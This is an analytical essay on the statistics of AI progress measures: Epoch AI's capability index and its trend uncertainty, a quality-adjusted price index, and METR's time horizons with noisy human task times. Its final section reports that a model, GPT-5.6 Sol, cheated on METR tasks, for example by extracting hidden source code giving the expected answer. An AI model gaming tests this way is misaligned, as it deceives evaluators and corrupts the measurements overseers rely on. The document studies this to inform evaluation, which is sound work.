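A latent score depends on the choice of benchmarks. This is a more basic problem than noise, because no true value exists to check the score against. Two weightings of the benchmarks can rank the same models differently without either ranking being mistaken. Suppose one model has a capability of 165 on coding benchmarks and 155 on all others, while a second has 158 and 160. If coding benchmarks carry 30% of the weight, the second model is ahead, 159.4 to 158.0. If they carry half, the first is ahead, 160 to 159.

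The weights come from the fit. In a fit with a single capability, a score's weight is roughly 1/SE², or

α²p(1 − p) / (4σ_b²)

so a steep benchmark with little noise counts most. With equal noise and a score of 50% on each, ARC-AGI would count almost seven times as much as WeirdML. A benchmark looks steep and quiet when its results agree with those of most other benchmarks. One that tests an unusual but important skill looks noisy, and the fit turns its weight down. The index therefore leans towards whatever the collected benchmarks have in common, and a collection with many similar tests of maths or coding would shift the common part in their direction.

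Epoch AI acknowledges that the index has the same limitations as the benchmarks it uses. It looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Because developers may report only flattering scores, it runs its own evaluations and takes results from independent leaderboards, and it reports these results whatever they are. Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks, which inflates their models' ECI. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, in which case proprietary models are further ahead than their ECI scores indicate.

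Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch employee described plans to let users who disagree with the selection of benchmarks define their own subset. That would address the objection better than a wider interval would, because readers could see which rankings depend on the selection.

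As a rough check on the scale's stability, we can compare Ho and colleagues' 2025 scale, which has 17 well-known models from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, with the ECI values of September 2026. If we rescale the 2025 figures so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the other 15 models differ from their ECI values by an average of 0.9 points, and by at most 2.3. The estimates for older models hardly moved, although Epoch AI had added new models and benchmark results in the meantime. The two fits share many scores, though, and both draw on the kinds of tests that Epoch AI collects. The agreement shows that the scale is stable as the collection grows, but a collection built around different skills could still rank the models differently.

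## From uncertain capability scores to a rate of progress

Analysts calculate most published rates of AI progress in two stages. They first estimate each model's capability, then fit a line to the estimates as though they were data. The second stage discards the uncertainty intervals from the first and any record of which errors the models' estimates share.

### Epoch AI's frontier trend

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The estimate comes from a line fitted to 13 models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, each of which had the highest ECI when it came out. A similar line for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year.

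These rates use scores as of 1 September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a dated list of work by the head of its capabilities-tracking team, Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 164 and GPT-6 Astra 166. Adding both to the 13 models changes the slope only from 14.2 to 14.1. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, at the very top of the range that the September trend predicted for that month. Epoch AI also changed its method in November, so part of the jump may come from the new scale.

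### A line through the point estimates

The simplest procedure has three steps:

1. Take one ECI score for each model.
2. Keep the models that beat every earlier score.
3. Fit a line to them by least squares.

For Epoch AI's 13 models, this gives a rate of 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of 0.63 and a 90% interval of 13.1 to 15.3. The scores lie about 1.16 points from the line.

As with compute, that interval accounts for real scatter and for independent errors of equal size. But ECI scores have errors in common across models. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of a new, hard benchmark, it makes the scores too high for the recent models tested on it, but for few older ones. This raises the late end of the trend line, much as a drifting utilisation assumption does on a compute chart.

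We can use Epoch AI's interval for each model to calculate how much errors in the scores could change the slope. Independent errors would give the slope a standard deviation of 0.84 points a year. Perfectly aligned errors, with late models' scores too high whenever early models' scores were too low, would give it a standard deviation of 2.4. Both exceed the reported 0.63.

The residuals are also weak evidence of shared errors. The published intervals imply a typical error of 1.4 points, but the scores lie closer to the fitted line than that. With only 13 models this could be chance, but we would also expect it if neighbouring models' errors were positively correlated.

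### Two models with no error bars

The ECI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models were released 413 days apart, so a line through them would rise by 17.7 points a year whatever the benchmark results, and the interval around that slope would have zero width.

Because the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, errors in measuring these two anchors shift the other models' scores instead. Suppose GPT-5's benchmark results underrate it by one point, or 5% of the gap between the anchors. Correcting this would leave GPT-5 at 150 but move every other model's score closer to 130. Claude Fable 5 would fall from 162.5 to 160.9, and the trend from 14.2 to 13.5 points a year. On a scale with a fixed unit, the same correction would change the slope by only 0.02, because GPT-5 came out near the middle of the period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affects the unit as much as GPT-5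 does, although it isn't one of the 13 models in the trend.

A one-point error in GPT-5's score would be fairly large. The interval for GPT-5.1's score runs from 148.6 to 150.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for the gap between the two models' scores, including any error in GPT-5's.

The slope is easier to interpret as a ratio. At 14.2 points a year, the frontier gains the distance between the two anchors every 17 months. An error in the size of a point would not change the ratio between this slope and the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, because it would change both by the same percentage. An error that stretched only the upper part of the scale would not cancel out, and could make progress appear to accelerate.

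### A line for every draw

The second procedure keeps the shared errors by repeating the whole calculation on many plausible versions of the index:

1. Draw one complete set of capabilities for all models.
2. Convert the set to the ECI scale using the two anchors' values in that draw.
3. Go through the models by release date and keep each one that beats all its predecessors.
4. Fit a line and save its slope.
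5. After many draws, report the range that holds the middle 90% of the slopes.

Epoch AI did this with 500 bootstrap samples of the index. The newer Bayesian index provides posterior draws for the same purpose. If a hard benchmark is estimated to be easier in one draw, the scores of all the affected models are lower in that draw, so the correlations between them don't have to be worked out separately.

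Epoch AI also published a forecast range for the next record model at each date. The way this range widens over time implies that the 500 slopes have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points a year. If they are roughly normal, their 90% interval is about 12.3 to 17.5 points a year, more than twice as wide as the interval from the point estimates. The narrower interval overstates the precision because much of the error is shared.

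The record holders change between draws. GPT-5 Pro's score of 150.3 is barely above GPT-5's fixed 150, so it sets no record in at least a third of draws. Claude Opus 5, at 161.6, has a lower point estimate than Claude Fable 5 but still sets a record in some draws, which extends the line by 45 days. Fixing the list of records in advance would leave out this uncertainty.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores biases records upward. Choosing the records again in each random draw leaves this bias in place and can increase it, because the draw adds noise to estimates that already contain some. The middle of Epoch AI's forecast range rises by 14.9 points a year, compared with 14.2 for the central line. More than half of this difference comes from lopsided intervals for individual models. For example, o1-mini's interval extends 3.7 points below its score but only 1.4 above. The selection of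 records may explain the rest, since scores are less certain for the newest models.

The interval for the slope also leaves out the possibility that developers might have released somewhat better or worse models. Every draw contains the same released models, so the slopes vary only because of errors in the scores. Adding each fitted line's own standard error would include the missing variation, but it would count independent measurement error twice, as the random factors in Sevilla and colleagues' bootstrap did.

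The same double counting probably makes Epoch AI's forecast range too wide. The range uses the scatter within each bootstrap sample and is 6.1 points wide on GPT-5's release date. The ordinary prediction formula gives a width of 4.3 points, although it leaves out shared errors.

### One program for scores and trend

A joint program estimates capabilities, benchmark difficulties and the trend at the same time. The obvious way to build one is to replace the nearly flat prior on capability with `C ~ normal(a + r * t, omega)`. But that line would describe the average model, and the index includes many small models that were never near the frontier. A frontier needs a line that models can fall short of:

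```stan
parameters {
  real a;
  real r;                    // growth on the raw scale
  real<lower=0> typical_gap;
  vector<lower=0>[M] gap;    // distance below the frontier
}
transformed parameters {
  vector[M] C = a + r * t - gap;
}
model {
  gap ~ exponential(1 / typical_gap);
}
generated quantities {
  real g = 20 * r / (C[gpt5] - C[sonnet]);
}
```

The full program also includes the benchmark equations and the remaining priors. `M` is the number of models, and `g` is the growth rate in ECI points per year. The program doesn't select record models, because it uses every model to estimate the frontier. Economists use similar stochastic frontier models to compare firms with the most efficient ones in their industry.

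The posterior interval for `g` accounts for errors in the scores, correlations between those errors, and real differences between models, but only if the frontier is straight and the gaps follow the assumed distribution.

A simplified example shows how the three procedures differ. Suppose 13 record models have the same release dates as Epoch AI's, and their scores have a real scatter of 0.8 points and independent errors of 0.8 points. The last column adds a shared error that tilts the whole scale by a random amount (standard deviation 1.5 points a year). The list of records stays fixed.

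| Source of the uncertainty | Slope uncertainty, independent errors only | Slope uncertainty, shared error added |
|---|---|---|
| Line through point estimates | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Slopes across draws | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Slopes across draws, plus each line's standard error | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| Joint program with correct assumptions | 0.61 | 1.62 |

When the errors are all independent, the simple line fit gives the right uncertainty, and the drawn slopes vary too little. When there is a large shared error, the simple fit gives well under half the true uncertainty, and the spread of the drawn slopes comes close to it. Epoch AI's case looks more like the last column.

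The joint program gives the correct answer in both columns, but it changes the scores. Its trend acts as a prior on capability, so two models with identical answers on every benchmark could get different scores because one came out later. GPT-5 Pro, for example, has an ECI of 150.3 with an error of about 1.1, while the trend for record models predicts 152.4 for its release date. If scatter around the trend were normal with a standard deviation of 0.8, a joint fit would raise GPT-5 Pro's score to 151.7 without any new test result.

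Estimating capability scores jointly with the trend would be a serious problem during a slowdown. Suppose a model expected to set a record in January 2027 has benchmark results that imply an ECI of 165, with an error of 2 points, when the trend predicts 170. If the trend's position were known exactly, the joint estimate would be 169.3. The joint fit would attribute most of the 5-point shortfall to benchmark error, even though it was the first sign of slower progress. Epoch AI's *Methodology* prevents this by leaving release dates out of the capability fit.

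There is a compromise for analysts who want a good interval but don't want to alter the scores. They can calculate the covariance matrix V of the scores from the posterior draws, then fit the trend to the point estimates:

```stan
w ~ multi_normal(a + g * t, add_diag(V, square(sigma)));
```

This line counts each error once and includes the correlations. It still needs a list of record models, so an analyst would have to check how much the slope depends on that list. It also needs the draws or the full matrix, not just the published intervals.

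### When capability explains price

In a trend over time, the draws mainly affect the width of the interval. When capability is the explanatory variable, they can also bias the slope. Zhu (2026) encountered this problem in *The Price of Intelligence* when estimating how fast the price of AI falls at a fixed level of capability.

Zhu estimated capability from benchmark scores, then regressed posted prices on it:

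log pᵢₜ = α + βθᵢ + δₜ + scatter

Here p is the price per token, θ is capability in standard deviations, and β is the price gradient, or how much the log price rises with capability. The month effects δ trace the price at constant capability. Averaging over the models on sale gives

change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year. Quality-adjusted prices fell only because the models on sale became more capable, so the estimated fall depends heavily on β. If error in θ shrinks β, the index adjusts too little for improvements in capability and understates the fall in prices.

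Zhu compared three ways of handling the error. The rates below are annual falls in the natural log of price, with 95% intervals. The last column leaves out six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models because those six behaved differently for models released in different years, which may be a sign of contamination.

| Treatment of capability | Median price gradient | Annual fall, all linking benchmarks | Annual fall, without the six |
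|---|---|---|---|
| Draws based on benchmark scores alone | 0.56 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Point estimates, ignoring error | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

A fall of 0.51 means prices drop by 40% a year, and 0.89 means 59%. Zhu chose the treatment in the first row before seeing the results. An earlier version of the study, with data to August 2026, put the rate for that treatment at 0.73, which was too high by nearly half because the August prices shared an error. They came from live web pages, while all the other prices came from archived copies. Models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so Zhu attributed the index's August fall to the new source and ended the revised index in July.

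**Why draws flatten the gradient.** Zhu drew 20 values of capability for each model, calculated the index with each set and combined the results. The variance of the combined estimate is the average variance within a set plus 1 + 1/20 times the variance between sets. This includes uncertainty about capability in the interval, but it also moves the estimate. Classical error in the point estimates already flattens the gradient. If each draw adds a second error of the same size, the share of the true gradient that remains is

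σ² / (σ² + 2τ²)

where σ is now the spread of true capability. With the earlier values of 0.8 for σ and 0.4 for τ, the draws keep 67% of the gradient, compared with 80% for the point estimates.

The flattening happens because Zhu made the draws without using prices. If an expensive model has mediocre benchmark results, its price is evidence that those results understate its capability, because capable models tend to cost more, so a draw that used the price would tend to be higher. Ignoring the price makes a draw as likely to be too low as too high, which weakens the link between price and capability. In Zhu's data, the draws reduced the gradient to 0.61 times its value with point estimates. The median standard error is only 0.135, but the largest is above 3, so a minority of poorly measured models probably causes much of the reduction.

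Epoch AI's trend avoids this bias even though its draws ignore release dates. Capability is the outcome variable in that fit, so extra noise in it doesn't bias the slope, except through the selection of record-setting models. The ECI's prior is also too wide to flatten the trend by pulling all models towards a common average.

Including price in the draws would remove the bias from Zhu's gradient. It would also let a high price raise a model's estimated capability, which is hard to defend in a scale meant to measure quality independently of price.

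**Regression calibration.** This method replaces each estimate with the expected true value given that estimate:

θ̃ᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢ(θ̂ᵢ − μᵢ), with λᵢ = σ² / (σ² + τᵢ²)

Here θ̂ is the original estimate, and μ is the average capability of models that entered the market in the same month. Zhu estimated σ² by taking the variance of the estimates around μ and subtracting the average squared standard error, which gave 0.275. The adjusted estimate keeps 94% of the original's distance from μ if the standard error is 0.135, but only 22% if it is 1. The remaining error is Berkson error, which doesn't flatten the gradient, provided the original errors were classical and unrelated to price.

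The estimated rate also depends on the choice of μ. Replacing the monthly averages with a linear trend gives a fall of 0.79 a year, and using a single average for all models gives a fall of 0.63. The single average pulls the estimated capability of poorly measured new models towards that of much older ones, which removes some real progress from the estimate.

Zhu's calibrated gradient (0.75) is lower than the one from point estimates (0.89), although correcting for classical error of equal size should raise it. This could happen if price rose most steeply with estimated capability among the poorly measured models, since calibration reduces their influence most. In that case a single gradient doesn't describe the market well, and the calibrated one isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is right.

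We can't tell from the widths of the intervals which estimate is more accurate either. Zhu calibrated the scores once and then resampled only the prices, so the interval around 0.75 leaves out uncertainty about capability. The interval around 0.51 includes that uncertainty but is centred on the most attenuated estimate.

Removing the six suspect benchmarks had a larger effect than changing the treatment of error. It lowered the rate based on point estimates from 0.89 to 0.38. The order of the models hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the distances between them did, and the price gradient fell by half. The rise in average capability barely changed, going from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. A growth rate for the ECI also depends on distances between models, so a stable ranking doesn't show that 14 points a year is right.

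## Noisy human task times in METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI progress in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long skilled people take. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and reports how long the frontier horizon takes to double. Independent errors in the horizons would leave that trend right on average, as they do on a compute chart. But METR estimates each horizon with a separate regression, whose explanatory variable, task length, is a noisy measurement of how long people take. That noise can bias the horizons before anyone fits a trend to them.

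### The success curve

The 2026 version of METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second to more than 20 hours of human work. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

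h₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by the statistician Alexander Barry, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those values imply a shallow curve, with a slope (β) of about 0.6. The predicted success rate is 81% on one-hour tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is so shallow, raising success on long tasks by five percentage points lengthens the 50% horizon by about 40%.

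Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR gets its intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. Extra attempts at the same task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A horizon's precision therefore depends mainly on how many tasks are close to it in length, and few tasks are long enough to test the best models.

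### How noisy the human times are

METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. About 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The share is much higher among long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

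Barry used the spread of times among people who finished the same task to estimate how far one attempt typically falls from the task's true length, and compared METR's early estimates with later human times for the same tasks to find the error in those estimates. Barry assumed both errors were normally distributed on the log scale.

| Source of the task length | τ (natural log) | τ (OOM) | 80% of values fall within |
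|---|---|---|---|
| One successful human attempt | 0.78 | 0.34 | about 3 times the true length |
| Average of four attempts | 0.39 | 0.17 | 1.6 times |
| Researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 0.46 | about 4 times |

One person's time on a task is thus roughly as uncertain as a compute figure that Epoch AI labels Confident, and a researcher's estimate of that time falls between Confident and Likely. METR has an advantage over compute databases because timing several people on the same task gives repeated measurements.

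In a forum comment, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the average human time for the task. A τ of 1.05 alone would put 70% in that range. Noise in the human times could explain the difference, because combining 1.05 with the 0.78 for a single attempt gives 1.31, which would put 60% within a factor of 3.

The normal distribution probably understates the largest errors. Korenblit, a data science student who built a measurement-error model of METR's data, found that people's times on the same task have heavy tails, and that a Student t distribution fits them much better than a normal one on the log scale. Some errors are visible without statistics. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that its author made in an easy and a hard version. METR's dataset gives 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the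 hard one.

All models attempt the same tasks, so an error in a task's length affects the results for all of them. Timing more people would average out this error, but testing more models does not.

### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimated

Like the highest compute estimates, the longest recorded task lengths are more likely to be too high than too low.

Suppose the logs of the true task lengths in a suite follow a normal distribution centred on one hour, with a standard deviation of 2, or a factor of 7.4. If a researcher estimates a task at 16 hours, the best guess for its true length is 8.8 hours. If the 16 hours is instead the average of four people's times, the best guess is 14.5 hours.

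This changes the horizon as well. Write m for the average log length and λ for the reliability ratio, σ²/(σ² + τ²). Tasks with a recorded length t have an average true log length of m + λ(log t − m), and the model solves half of them when this equals log h. The horizon on the recorded scale, ĥ, is therefore

log ĥ = m + (log h − m)/λ

Noise flattens the curve, as in a linear fit, but it also pushes the 50% crossing away from the middle of the suite. With an average τ of 0.8, λ is 0.86, and a true horizon of 8 hours appears as 11.2 hours. A true horizon of one hour is unchanged, and one of 10 minutes appears as 7.5 minutes. The 80% horizon has a further downward bias, because a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length.

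The argument assumes classical error. A careful expert might instead give a best guess that already allows for how rare 16-hour tasks are. That would be Berkson error, and the estimates for long tasks would not be too high on average. We can test this on tasks that have both an estimate and measured human times. If the errors are classical, the highest estimates should tend to exceed the measured times. But only tasks that somebody finished can be used, and few of those are long.

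Leaving out failed attempts may have the opposite effect. METR does this when it averages human times, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If some of them failed because the task was too long, the recorded times are too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

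To check the effect of the long tasks, Barry capped all recorded task lengths at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, which means those models would be expected to solve more than half of the tasks at the cap. A few greatly overestimated tasks therefore do not explain the long horizons, but the cap would not correct overestimates recorded as less than eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six.

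### SIMEX

To estimate the whole effect, Barry used SIMEX, or simulation-extrapolation. Nobody can take the noise out of the recorded lengths, but an analyst can add more, see how the horizon responds, and project the response backwards. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the noise sizes as known: 0.78²/n for the variance of a log length averaged over n successful attempts, and 1.05² for an estimate.
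2. Pick a noise level k and make 200 copies of the task list. In each copy, multiply every recorded length by a random factor whose log has k times the variance in step 1. (Barry left the shortest tasks alone, since METR timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.)
3. Refit the success curve to each copy and record the horizon.
4. Repeat for other values of k, and fit the curve h_k = h₀ exp(ck), where h₀ is the horizon from the original data.
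5. Set k to −1, which gives a corrected horizon of h₀ exp(−c).

The original data already contain noise, so a copy at level k has 1 + k times the original noise variance. This variance would be zero at k = −1, but a simulation can't add negative noise variance, so the last step, extrapolating to k = −1, relies entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

An exponential is a sensible shape. In the normal example above, the horizon at noise level k is

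log h_k = log h + (1 + k)(log h − m)τ²/σ²

which is a straight line in k, as step 4 assumes. A true horizon of 8 hours appears as 11.2 hours in the original data and 15.6 hours when the noise variance is doubled. Both steps multiply the horizon by 1.4, so going back one step from 11.2 recovers the 8 hours exactly. METR's task lengths don't follow a normal distribution, so there the exponential is only an approximation.

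For Opus 4.6, the SIMEX correction lowered the 50% horizon from an uncorrected 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. Barry repeated the correction with other success curves, and with only the private tasks, whose text and solutions METR has not published.

| Success curve | 50% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) |
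| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling on success | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) |

The corrected values for each set of tasks are close together, although the uncorrected ones were not. With one slope for all models, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes even before the correction. The shared slope probably resists noise because it also draws on weaker models, whose curves have plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% crossing. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of Opus 4.6's curve, so when the model has its own slope, extra noise flattens the curve and moves the crossing to longer tasks. The shared slope also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better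 than any other curve Barry tried, so it would be a good default even if task lengths were exact.

Leaving out the public tasks affects the horizon about as much as the noise does. It lowers Opus 4.6's uncorrected horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry saw the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

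Barry warned that the true reduction from correcting for noise could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The range comes from simulations in which Barry added as much noise as the data already contain. For Opus 4.6, 95% of the results lay between no change and a 150% increase, and applying the same ratios in reverse gives reductions of 0% and 60%. SIMEX corrects for the average effect of noise, but the particular errors in METR's suite could have had a much larger or smaller effect.

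### What noise does to the doubling time

An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate or the doubling time, just as on a compute chart. The error in the horizons themselves can still be large. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

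A bias confined to the newest models does change the pace. In Barry's analysis, noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it lowers only the recent end of the line. The 36% reduction for Opus 4.6 removes 0.65 doublings. How much that matters depends on where the comparison starts:

| Comparison with Opus 4.6 | Doubling time as recorded | After a 36% reduction | After a 60% reduction |
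|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023) | 138 days | 151 days | 167 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about 60 minutes, February 2025) | 97 days | 118 days | 153 days |

Each of these comparisons uses only two models. A line fitted to all the models would move less, because most of its points would not change. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through to the fitted trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%.

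METR found in an earlier sensitivity test that adding independent noise to human times made little difference to its results. It also argued that errors related to task length would not affect the doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000. If the overestimate grew steadily from nothing for the shortest tasks to a factor of 2.5 for the longest, four orders of magnitude would look like 4.4, and growth would look 10% faster than it is. That is reassuring for the trend since 2019, but much less so for whether progress sped up in 2025. Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could create or hide an acceleration.

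ErnestScribbler raised a related concern that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled professionals. The public data cannot show whether it did. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than the people who did the easy tasks would have needed. The newest models' estimated horizons would then be too short, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

Changing the tasks has moved the trend more than any of the tested corrections for noise. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

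METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes an appendix on difficulty estimation and human timing. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and adds tasks with much longer estimated human times. Longer tasks help to estimate the far end of the success curve, but if their lengths are mostly estimates, each one adds more noise than a task that people have completed.

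### Moss's Bayesian reanalysis

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted the success curves and the trend together in a Stan program. METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In Moss's model, difficulty rises linearly with log human time, but each task can be harder or easier than its length predicts. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI models as a task 4.7 times as long.

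Assuming steady exponential growth, the doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own figure. A quadratic trend, in which growth accelerates, fitted the data equally well. The average forecast for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with steady growth and November 2027 with the quadratic trend. For a 125-year horizon, the average forecasts were July 2032 and December 2029, respectively.

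Moss was only partly right to warn that these intervals were too narrow because the program treats human times as exact. If a task's recorded length is too low, the task looks unusually hard for its length, and the program treats the error as part of the task's departure from the line. The intervals therefore already include independent noise, much as the standard error of a compute trend does. They leave out errors that many tasks share, such as a habit of overestimating long ones. The results of Korenblit's version, which models the noise in human times, hardly changed when the assumed noise in researchers' estimates rose from 0.8 to 1.25.

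Failing to separate noise from real differences in difficulty is a bigger problem for 80% horizons. Moss distinguished the "typical" horizon, the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty, from the "marginal" horizon, the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because some short tasks are very hard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published figure of about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten.

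Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, since it fits one curve to every task of a given length, including hard ones. Moss accepted that calling METR's figures typical was wrong. Barry agreed that the marginal definition is right, but Barry's separate Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading models.

Barry's best guess was that the disagreement came from the estimated task lengths. Moss used one spread for all tasks, so errors in researchers' estimates made tasks of equal length look more varied in difficulty than they are. Barry treated estimated and measured lengths separately. The size of the noise makes this explanation plausible. Moss's factor of 4.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.55 on the natural log scale, and for tasks with estimated lengths, a τ of 1.05 could account for nearly half of the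 variance, leaving a factor of about 3.1. An analysis that treats the whole 4.7 as real variation in difficulty will overestimate how many short tasks are very hard, and so underestimate the marginal horizon.

METR's curve and Moss's program both assume that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time. Nguyen and Fithian questioned this and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch probably reflects the tasks themselves, because noise of the same size at every length would not obviously flatten just one part of the scale. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting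 them to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. The growth on the chart is therefore less in doubt than the number of minutes assigned to a particular model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

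The highest of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. By comparison, SIMEX changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of 1.6. More accurate human task times would not have narrowed the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, because all three figures use the same task lengths.

Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for exploiting flaws in the test. If newer models cheat more often, the first choice will also bend the trend downwards and the second will bend it upwards. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. To judge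 whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that it was not far ahead of its rivals.
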